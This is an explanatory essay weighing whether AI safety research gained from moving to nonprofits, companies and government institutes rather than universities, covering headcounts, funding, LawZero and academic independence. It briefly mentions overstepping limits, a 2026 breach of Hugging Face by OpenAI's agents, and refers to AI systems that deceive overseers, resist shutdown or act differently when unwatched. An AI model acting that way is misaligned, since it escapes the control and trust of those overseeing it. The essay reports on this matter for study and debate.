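# Did AI Safety Research Benefit from Working Outside Universities?

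## Where AI safety research is done, and what "benefited" means

AI safety research is work intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves) and interpretability (working out why a system produces the outputs it does). Academics laid the foundations of machine learning, and some safety research is done in universities, but much of the best-known work has come from small nonprofits and from the companies that build the most capable systems. People in the field disagree about whether safety research has benefited from this arrangement.

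There is no agreed definition of AI safety research. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition of camps: some researchers ask only whether models do what they should, some worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, and others regard that worry as a distraction from harms already happening. Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on the definition used. Georgetown University analysts used one broad enough to include bias and found roughly 30,000 safety papers over five years, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *AI safety technical research* covers only technical work on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its future, and estimates that about 300 people were doing it in 2022.

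### The four settings

University groups form around a professor, who applies for grants, chooses the doctoral students and postdocs, and decides with them what to publish. One example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of this work receives public money. Two US federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave $20 million to TRAILS, a consortium of four universities, according to *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026). Its newest projects cover safer drones, how people express trust in AI, and how local governments handle AI policy, so a good part of its work is "safety" only in a broad sense. Federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research itself, according to Transformer's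 *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and researchers mostly turn to private donors.

Safety nonprofits are research organisations outside both universities and AI companies, funded mainly by donations and grants. Redwood Research, which investigated the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) singles out him and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research on threats to humanity. A nonprofit can hire whom it likes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for instance, said it was open to people with no research background, according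 to 80,000 Hours. A nonprofit's managers also decide what to publish and when, although a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a company's models or safeguards) may have signed a contract that limits what it can disclose.

An AI company here means a firm that trains frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Investors and customers fund the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers. The company hires them and has editorial control, the power to approve, change or block what they publish. Outsiders can't easily see how heavily companies use that power. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, mainly checking how they would look. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, remembered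 more freedom for research with no commercial use, but thought things were probably different now.

Government institutes are the newest setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023. Taxpayers fund it, it hires as a government body, and the government makes the final decision on what it releases.

A few organisations don't fit this scheme. Conjecture and Goodfire are for-profit startups that do alignment or interpretability research. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The product it promises is a superintelligence, so whether its work counts as safety research depends on how far one believes that the product will be safe.

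### What researchers can get at

The settings also differ in how closely their researchers can examine a model. Researchers with API access can send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs, but they cannot see the computations that produce those outputs. They can still test whether the model gives dangerous advice, or whether it behaves differently after a hint that nobody is watching.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers can use such models for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. However, the developer may keep the training data private, and the model may not be a frontier model. Internal access is access to a model's parameters, training data, training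 runs or unreleased versions.

Where a researcher works does not fully determine whether they have internal access or only API access. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

### A short chronology

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000, and his writing there drew many of today's researchers into AI safety. Universities followed with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016.

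By then machine learning as a whole was moving into companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for between $400 million and $600 million, and Facebook, Twitter and Intel were buying AI firms too, as Work (2016) recounts in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Dario Amodei left it in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. The safety researchers who joined companies in these years were therefore partly following their discipline, so failings peculiar to universities don't fully explain the move.

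The nonprofits multiplied after 2020. Redwood and ARC date from 2021, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI from 2022, and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research from 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the fullest list of such organisations. Of the 33 nonprofits and independent researchers it lists as still active, 30 started in 2021 or later, whereas half of the 16 university groups started earlier. Among the pioneers, the Oxford institute closed in 2024 and, according to McAleese, MIRI ended its technical research the same year and turned to advocacy.

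### How many people, and how much money

McAleese estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 or so on policy, governance and advocacy. The analysis groups the technical organisations by topic. Regrouped by employer, its 604 technical staff divide like this:

| Setting | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Largest entries |
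|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independents | 259 | METR 31, Apart Research 30 |
| University groups | 131 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| AI companies | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| For-profit startups | 73 | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Government | 51 | UK AISI 50 |

McAleese acknowledges that each figure is an "intuitive guess" made after looking at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and output. The list originally included Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40, and now gives it 30. It places Krueger's group at Cambridge, though Transformer places him at the University of Montreal. The nonprofit row includes 20 people at MATS, which mainly trains researchers. One commenter noticed that the new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% larger.

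The company row is the least reliable. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a far higher count in a column that Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai had searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her and identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese lists 85 at the first three companies and has no entry for xAI. At Anthropic, Glass.ai identified 119 safety staff, while McAleese lists 40.

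Much of the gap comes from different definitions of who works on safety. Glass.ai included security work, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), while McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that her figures were too low, but none supplied a better one.

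Which setting has the most safety researchers depends on the count used. Nonprofits are easily the largest group in McAleese's numbers, but companies are the largest if Glass.ai's figure of 373 is used for them. University groups make up between a seventh and a fifth of the total in either case. These figures cover only people who present themselves as safety researchers, and 80,000 Hours points out that a lot of relevant academic work, such as research on adversarial examples or hidden backdoors in models, isn't labelled as safety research. The low university share may also be specific to the English-speaking world. In China the research groups are concentrated at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), and McAleese's technical list includes only one Chinese group, which has ten people at Peking University.

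Funding is even harder to divide by setting. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer (which itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving), but that total combines funding for nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Even less information is available about company spending. Olson recalls that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year, so announcements are a poor guide to spending. Pay gives some idea of the gap between universities and companies, since the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

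### Why the division is blurred

Work, who interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers in 2016, called the distinction between industry and academia "somewhat crude". It is cruder in safety research, where people move between companies, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded ARC, and now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR began as a project of ARC, and its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Two former Google employees are behind Sampura Research, a new nonprofit that has raised $6.5 million to build a system in which humans and AI jointly check other AI systems.

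Some professors keep their university posts while they work for a company or run a nonprofit. Students also work across settings. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, so a doctoral student may spend some months on a project with a supervisor from a nonprofit or a company, and the resulting paper may list two or three affiliations. Credit for that paper is hard to assign to one setting, because the university trained the student, a donor paid for the placement, and the company may have supplied the model.

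Some AI safety funding is also tied to AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI investments, and counts AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of safety funding. If that is right, a nonprofit's budget can rise and fall with AI companies' valuations even if no company donates to it.

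### Compared with what?

The field benefited from working outside universities if, as a result, there is more useful safety research, it arrived sooner, or outsiders have better grounds for believing it. Judging this requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people who argue about it often seem to have different alternatives in mind.

Comparing what these people did with what they would have done in universities comes closest to isolating the effect of the institution itself, with its teaching duties, peer review and lower pay, but also its freedom from a company's editorial control. The comparison assumes that universities would have offered them posts and that they would have accepted, which is doubtful for anyone without a doctorate.

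Research outside universities can also be compared with what would have happened if donors had given the same money to universities. Different people would have done the research, probably on different topics, since professors choose their own. This comparison is reasonable for nonprofits, but it makes little sense for company teams, because a company that closed its safety team would be unlikely to give the savings to a university.

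Another comparison is with a world where companies still built models but there were no outside organisations, neither nonprofits nor company safety teams. Some of their researchers would have become academics, some would have done ordinary product work and some would have left AI. This is the easiest standard for work outside universities to meet, and anyone who treats a good nonprofit paper as enough to show a gain is relying on it.

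For Redwood Research, the answer depends heavily on the comparison. McAleese estimates that ten people there work on AI control, which means methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm even if the systems are unsafe. If those ten had worked at a university, they might well have written similar papers more slowly, in which case the benefit of being outside is real but modest. If Redwood's $36 million had gone to universities instead, it could have funded about seventy rounds of grants like the latest from TRAILS, which spent just over $515,000 on five projects. That overstates how much university research the money would buy, because these are seed grants and small by design. Nobody knows whether any of those 350 projects would have been about AI control, and the comparison could favour either side. If there had been no outside organisations at all, Redwood would not have existed to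 investigate the Hugging Face breach, and its staff might have worked for a company like the one they were investigating.

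## The case for working outside universities

Most people who defend research outside universities think universities are useful too. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field, with more peer-reviewed papers and fewer independent researchers. Steven Byrnes replied that nobody objects to academics doing good safety research, but that he wouldn't take money away from nonprofits and independent researchers on the general ground that academia is better. He said that some projects on his wish list suited universities and others were "a terrible fit". He thought the fit also depended on the person, since a professor is well placed to do safety research in a university and someone without credentials isn't.

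The post agreed that each project should go wherever suits it. People who work outside universities give four reasons why some projects suit universities badly: universities don't reward work on some important problems, they move slowly, they split effort among separate papers, and they can't look inside frontier models.

### Problems that universities don't reward

An academic who wants a permanent post has to impress hiring committees, reviewers and grant panels made up of people already established in the discipline. If they think a problem is silly, working on it is a bad career move. Alignment had that reputation for years. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them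 to a religion. Someone who founds an organisation outside a university can avoid these obstacles by finding one sympathetic donor.

Some defenders think academic incentives also distort the work of people who do take the problem seriously. In the forum debate, a participant named Simon argued that researchers who must keep publishing will avoid the core difficulties of alignment and choose questions they can answer with current systems or subproblems they can solve quickly. He wanted a few people of Paul Christiano's calibre to build a very deep understanding of the problem, and thought a much larger number of very good researchers would achieve less. The post's author replied that academic work requires the well-defined problems and concrete solutions that the field lacked, and that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made his breakthroughs in an academic way. Shannon is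 an awkward example because he did his most famous work at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company.

Simon's complaint also applies to nonprofits, since they publish papers too and some cite them as evidence of success. But outside a university, nobody's degree or tenure depends on the papers, so a founder who wants to spend three years on unpublishable work needs only a patient donor.

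A donor could also pay a university to work on the neglected problem. Byrnes doubted that this would work if the donor endowed a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. He suspected that universities would spend the money on whatever their professors were going to do anyway and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He had no such worry about a specific project under a professor such as Stuart Russell or Jacob Steinhardt, because a donor can judge that project on its merits and compare it with projects elsewhere.

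The claim about neglect depends on the fairly strong premise that academics would not have taken up these problems soon, even if donors had offered them grants for particular projects. It also depends on donors choosing well, because they can fund work that every department was right to reject.

### Acting without committees

Adam Gleave took his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell, worked at Google DeepMind and co-founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, where he is now chief executive, according to his profile on its website. He told Transformer that academic computer science is "not structured to support" work at the frontier, where training a single model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that AI systems run on), hundreds of millions of dollars and a dedicated team of expensive engineers.

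FAR.AI can't afford that either, so Gleave's case for his own organisation has to rest on mid-sized projects. In *Scaling AI safety research*, the podcast host Soroush Pour describes FAR.AI's niche as research that is "too resource-intensive for academia but not ready for commercialisation". On this view, some projects need more engineers and computing power than a professor can easily assemble, though far less than a frontier model needs, and companies ignore them because they won't make money any time soon.

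FAR.AI starts many projects quickly, then puts more people and money into those that look most promising. Its early work included finding weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go better than any human. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had grown to 12 full-time staff and produced 13 academic papers in the year and a half since it started. A manager there can drop a stalled project and reassign its engineers, which a professor can't easily do if a doctoral student's thesis depends on the project or an agency funded it for a stated purpose.

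Nonprofits also have more freedom in hiring. They set their own salaries, while a professor has to work with university pay. In Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, Saurabh Bagchi, a computer engineer at Purdue University, puts annual pay at roughly $25,000 to $35,000 for a doctoral student at a top research university and $60,000 to $90,000 for a postdoc, compared with about $150,000 for a new research scientist at Google DeepMind and around $250,000 for a senior one. A nonprofit may not match DeepMind's salaries, but no university rule stops it from trying. It can also hire less formally. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to deal with people he already knew than with strangers he had to check. Hiring this way saves time, but it also favours people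 who are already in the right social circle.

How much this matters depends on how soon one expects dangerous AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". In the forum debate, Simon said that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but "we need it in 10". Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin in 2060 loses very little if a paper is delayed by a few months, and might accept the delay in exchange for more careful work.

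The argument for working outside universities to get results sooner assumes that an early result is worth much more than a later and perhaps better one. It also assumes that the delay comes from the university rather than the research. If an experiment takes six months to run, it will take just as long at a nonprofit, whose director may spend much of that time asking donors for next year's budget.

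### Many people on one agenda

In computer science, doctoral students build their careers on papers that list them as first author, which usually means they did most of the work. Students in the same group therefore have good reason to work on separate questions. A professor who asked five of them to spend two years building one large research tool would be asking at least four to damage their prospects. Salaried staff have much less to lose, because an engineer who spends a year on software that other people's experiments depend on still has a job afterward and may even be promoted.

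One commenter in the forum debate made this argument more bluntly. They pointed out that companies and governments, rather than academic groups, build rocket ships and ultra-precise telescope mirrors, and suggested that big technical projects in AI follow the same pattern. Their example was mechanistic interpretability. They said it had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Someone replied that SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions, came out of universities.

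Another participant, Lukas, favoured small teams because he thought alignment was still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on its basic concepts and methods. He argued that progress in such a field often comes from one person or a tight-knit group whose members talk constantly, and rarely from many people working through a list of simplified problems. Many researchers outside universities seem to see their own situation this way. When Krueger asked why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

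It is hard to hold both of these views about the same problem. A large team can build a rocket because its engineers know what the rocket has to do, and Lukas's point was that nobody yet knows this about alignment. One commenter proposed that people in the safety community state the problems and design the benchmarks, and that academics solve them. The commenter's model was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed, and AlexNet, the university-built neural network that won the competition in 2012. This division would require only a fairly small community outside universities. Byrnes's side rejected it because they thought academics weren't obviously better even at problems that were already defined.

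Pooling effort helps only if the shared agenda is good. Five students on five projects will waste some of their time, but the variety gives some protection if the professor is wrong, which a team of twenty on one project does not have. FAR.AI's leaders apparently share this worry, since they contrast their own portfolio of projects with safety organisations that bet on a single research direction. So an organisation can work outside universities for speed and resources without accepting the argument for a single shared agenda.

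Gleave also thinks a doctorate can be worthwhile despite the pressure to produce papers. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), he argued that the field was short of research leads, people who can develop and evaluate new ideas, and that a doctorate was usually much better at producing them than independent research and engineering jobs. This is compatible with running a nonprofit, but it means organisations like his may depend on universities for their senior staff. Others in the field expect AI companies to train more alignment researchers than universities will, in which case the dependence would be temporary.

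### Models that nobody else can open

Company staff with internal access can study earlier stages of a model's training as well as the finished model, so if it behaves strangely, they can find out when the behaviour began. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company agrees. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models, and that without access to those models their work seems "less relevant".

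Academics can't get round the problem by training a comparable model of their own. Bagchi estimates that this would cost at least tens of millions of dollars, which no academic team even tries to raise. They can only experiment with prompts or fine-tune (train a little further) the models that companies have chosen to release. He lists computing power, data and large, well-paid teams as the main reasons to do AI security research in industry, but he doesn't consider them decisive. The ideas behind backpropagation (the procedure neural networks use to learn from their errors) and recurrent networks came from universities, and he thinks such ideas need imagination more than hardware.

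The argument from access works only if answering important safety questions requires studying the inner workings of frontier models. A company job adds little for questions that researchers can settle with an open-weight model or by sending prompts to a closed one. The argument also assumes that companies give their own safety staff the access they need, which some employees' accounts call into doubt, and that companies won't give outsiders the same access. A university group that could examine a company's models under a confidentiality agreement would have much of the benefit without anybody changing jobs.

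Access to closed models is a reason to work at a company, but not a reason to leave a university for a nonprofit, because a nonprofit has no more right to that access than a university does. The case for nonprofits has to rest on neglected problems, speed, shared agendas and a worry about companies, which Yoshua Bengio has expressed most prominently.

### LawZero

Bengio is a Montreal professor, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and the most-cited researcher in AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI. Companies mostly train their models to imitate what people write and then to give answers people rate highly. Bengio thinks both steps can teach a model to deceive, so he would instead train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

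He explained the method to 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview. Engineers would label most of the training text as things that somebody said, and a much smaller part, such as proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs, as facts. The model would then learn to find the underlying facts that best explain the data, including why people said what they said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. Because the model would distinguish facts from assertions, a user could ask it how likely a claim is to be true. The model would first be used as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and engineers would block the action if that chance was too high.

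Bengio's reasons for working at a nonprofit are mostly reasons for not working at a company. In its launch statement, his nonprofit, LawZero (2025), said it chose this structure to stay "insulated from market and government pressures". In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, and blamed competition between companies and between countries for the pressure to speed up. But a nonprofit can change. As Booth (2025) recounts in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, OpenAI also began as a nonprofit meant to counterbalance firms with profit motives, then opened a for-profit arm in 2019. Bengio answered that he at least had the benefit of hindsight, and that he wanted to avoid profit incentives and involve governments in LawZero's governance. Involving governments seems to conflict slightly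 with insulation from government pressure, unless he expects several governments to keep one another in check.

Bengio has much less to say against universities. Asked in June 2026 why he had never joined a big AI company, he said he had wanted to work for a mission he felt good about and had been "able to do that in academia" (transcript, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents*, 2026). LawZero was developed inside Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded and that Booth describes as an academic lab, and Mila remains its operating partner. Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director a few months before LawZero's launch to work more directly on the risks of AI.

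LawZero mainly adds scale and concentration to Bengio's university work. At its launch it had more than 15 researchers on a single programme and nearly $30 million from donors, and Bengio told Booth that he needed to raise more because the work would require significant computing power. By the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, donations had reached about $35 million, and he was negotiating with governments in the hope of raising hundreds of millions.

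Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition is so fierce that companies put all their attention, which is scarcer than money, into small improvements to the current recipe. He doesn't accuse them of ill will. He also admitted that people at the companies may not really understand his method, because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. His team would also fine-tune a larger existing model, which is much cheaper than training one but gives up the mathematical guarantee of honesty. If the results are good enough, he hopes companies will pay the billions a full-scale version would cost. The interviewer wondered whether companies would even notice the results, and Bengio shared the concern.

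### Companies or nonprofits?

People who favour working at companies argue that somebody has to put safety methods into the systems companies build, and that this requires staff who understand the methods and have some standing inside the firm. If every alignment researcher stayed away on principle, outsiders could publish excellent work and find nobody at the company able to use it. Advocates add that a firm's decisions depend partly on the views of the people in it. They argue that even slightly improving the odds that a leading company builds a safe system would be an extraordinary achievement for one person.

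Those who prefer nonprofits expect a company's leaders to welcome safety research when it improves the next product or reassures the public, and to obstruct it when it suggests that the company should slow down. A safety team may not get enough computing power, data or new staff, or its members may avoid a topic because they expect the company to block the paper. A nonprofit has less money, but its managers have no product to protect, so they can spend what they have on the problem. Advocates of nonprofits also argue that companies could still adopt the research, because their ordinary engineers could apply a good published method even without an alignment team.

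Critics worry that safety research at a company speeds up the development they want to slow. A technique that explains how a neural network works may help engineers make it more efficient, and a respected safety team may make it easier for the company to justify building the next model. An insight may also do little good outside the company if the researcher has signed an agreement not to share it.

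Defenders of company work think much of this criticism is selectively cynical. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so an employee who raises the subject is at least repeating the company head's public position. And while it is convenient for a well-paid company researcher to believe that ordinary machine-learning work will make AI safe, a nonprofit researcher has just as much motive to believe that the answer lies in theory and that they needn't compete with the industry's best engineers.

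Much of this dispute seems to depend on what successful alignment research will look like. Some people expect it to resemble ordinary deep learning, in which researchers closely observe each model's behaviour, work out how training produced it, and adjust the training of the next model. For them, working outside the companies is a serious handicap. Others think that present methods will fail on systems much more capable than their makers, and that the field needs an approach that companies are not pursuing. They give up less by working at a nonprofit, and have more to fear from an employer whose business depends on present methods. Bengio is somewhere in between. He wants a different training objective but expects to reuse most of the companies' existing tools, and he would eventually need money from them or a government to test the objective at full scale.

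## The case for universities as an independent check on industry

Bengio started a nonprofit to get away from market pressure. Other academics think universities already offer that protection, and that AI safety research lost some of it when much of the work moved outside them. Their main concern is whom the public should believe when somebody reports that a company's model is safe.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), both at the National University of Singapore, give a general version of the argument in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe academic authority as the ability of universities to produce and check knowledge independently of political or commercial power. They think it rests more on shared practices, such as peer review and open methods, than on individual expertise. They accept research outside universities in general, and mention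 Bell Labs and the Manhattan Project as places that did important work. But they think AI is different because it affects so much of society while a few firms hold the talent, data and computing power.

### Why an academic can publish bad news

Suppose a professor finds that a popular model gives dangerous advice far more often than its developer claims. If she has tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons, a complaint from the company is unlikely to get her fired. Her salary stays the same even if the finding delays a product. She can send the paper to a conference without a communications department's approval. If she publishes her prompts, code and data, other groups can repeat the test, including the company, which may be able to show that she was wrong.

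Tenure, a steady salary and the freedom to publish without approval protect the author. Open methods let others check the work, which matters because a tenured professor can still be mistaken or biased against a company.

Bagchi, the Purdue engineer, thinks this freedom outweighs industry's advantages. In the second part of his article for Communications of the ACM, he calls it "the lack of a muzzle". He argues that academics build their reputations by finding vulnerabilities, while company staff have little incentive to look hard for flaws in a product that earns their employer money. His examples are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who left Google DeepMind in 2025. Carlini is a weaker example because he moved to Anthropic, another AI company.

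A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. He also said people avoided projects they didn't expect the company to clear. If that is common, the damage is hard to measure, because nobody can count the projects that researchers decided not to start.

A dispute over editorial control began in 2020, when Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models. Her departure from Google followed. According to Fortune (2020), she had written the paper with four other Google scientists and a researcher at the University of Washington. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper didn't meet the company's standards. He complained that it ignored relevant work on reducing bias and arrived at short notice, according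 to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Protesting employees replied that Gebru's manager and a subject expert had approved it in September, and that managers later told the authors to retract it or remove their names, without giving written feedback.

Google had no such power over Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the paper and gave MIT Technology Review (2020) a copy. The paper appeared at a conference the following March. Dean may have been right about its weaknesses, but an employer can order its staff to drop a paper, while an academic referee who thinks it ignores important work can only keep it out of one conference, and the authors can try another.

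The argument for independence counts mainly against companies. A nonprofit's researchers don't have tenure, but they have no product to protect. The argument counts against nonprofits too only if donors constrain them more than a university constrains a professor. This is somewhat plausible, since a nonprofit that loses its main donor may have to close, while a tenured professor who loses a grant still gets paid. But the doctoral students and postdocs who run many university experiments don't have tenure, and some presumably hope to work for the companies whose models they are testing. Universities also depend on governments. Chesterman and Loy cite recent US experience as proof that research funding can be used to enforce ideological compliance.

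### Stanford's call for open science

*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes the argument from open methods. The institute's three co-directors, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li, wrote it with an associate director, Christopher Manning. They recall that Mark Zuckerberg came to the academic conference NeurIPS ten years earlier to announce Facebook's Fundamental AI Research unit. By October 2025, Meta had announced drastic cuts to that unit. Google DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and introduced six-month embargoes on papers. OpenAI and its competitors increasingly preferred blog posts to peer-reviewed publication.

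The four authors regard open research as a public good. When one group releases its data and code, others can build on them without repeating the work, and students can learn from them. The authors understand why companies under commercial pressure have stopped sharing their research this way, and they want universities to do it instead. Universities can be open, they argue, because they aren't organised around shareholder returns or product launches.

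Companies did a lot of the sharing that the authors want to preserve, though. Two of the authors' examples, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are free software libraries for building neural networks that came from Google and Facebook. So companies can be open when it suits them, and the case for universities is that they are less likely to stop sharing.

The argument also needs evidence about safety research in particular, because a company could keep the design of its best model secret and still publish everything it learns about making models safe. The Stanford paper covers AI research in general and doesn't show that safety papers are disappearing along with the rest, although an embargo or a stricter internal review could easily affect both. Its criticism also doesn't extend to nonprofits, which it names alongside universities as able to put openness ahead of short-term commercial gain.

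The Stanford group acknowledges that universities lack computing power, data, and the right balance of researchers and software engineers. It proposes "team science", in which research centres on several continents would share staff, computers and models. In an earlier brief from the same institute, *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) went further. They conceded that a professor with a few graduate students cannot match the pace and scale of industry research, and that universities would need less bureaucracy and new ways of giving credit for joint work. Gleave and other defenders of nonprofits say much the same. The Stanford group wants universities to adopt some features of the organisations that researchers have left them to join.

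### The tobacco comparison

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla argue that universities have already lost much of their independence. They compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer reached the public, US tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous, and looked for projects that blamed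 lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla identify four purposes in this spending: to look responsible, to influence universities, to steer scientists' choice of questions, and to find academics who would speak for the industry. They look for parallels in technology. Companies founded the Partnership on AI to study AI's effects on society, and the human-rights group Access Now later resigned because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla also checked professors' CVs at four leading universities. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 had received money from large technology companies.

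The comparison holds for how research is selected. A funder can bias a whole field without anyone falsifying a result, by choosing which proposals to pay for, and applicants soon learn what to propose. Peer review doesn't prevent this, because referees see only the work that somebody funded, and medicine had peer review throughout the years when the tobacco industry was funding research. Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed work by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit critical of the company, because Oracle, a rival, funded it.

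The comparison is weaker on intent. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents from technology companies, so they don't claim that these companies mean to distort research. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy.

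The comparison with tobacco is weakest on what the companies say about their products. Tobacco firms denied the danger, whereas AI companies' leaders warn of catastrophe and then, as Transformer argues, present themselves as the people who can be relied on to build the technology safely. A company in that position would benefit more from research showing that its own methods can manage a real danger than from research showing that the danger is imaginary, so one should look for bias in the first kind.

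The tobacco council gave its grants to scientists at universities, so its history is a reason to be wary of industry money at any institution. A university group with a company grant may be more exposed to industry influence than a nonprofit without one. The history would count against nonprofits only if their donors stood to gain from particular findings, which is possible if Chen is right about the major donors' AI investments.

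Abdalla and Abdalla propose separating AI ethics research from computer science departments and keeping company money out of it, while allowing that money for technical problems. This division is hard to apply to AI safety, because whether a model will resist its overseers is a technical question whose answer could stop a release worth billions of dollars.

### Universities that depend on companies

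Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* describes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later advised the US Federal Trade Commission, as one of the most vocal critics of industry's "capture" of academic computer science. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) wrote that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. A handful of companies owned the data and computing power, so academics who wanted to study modern AI needed the companies' help, even if they never applied to them for money.

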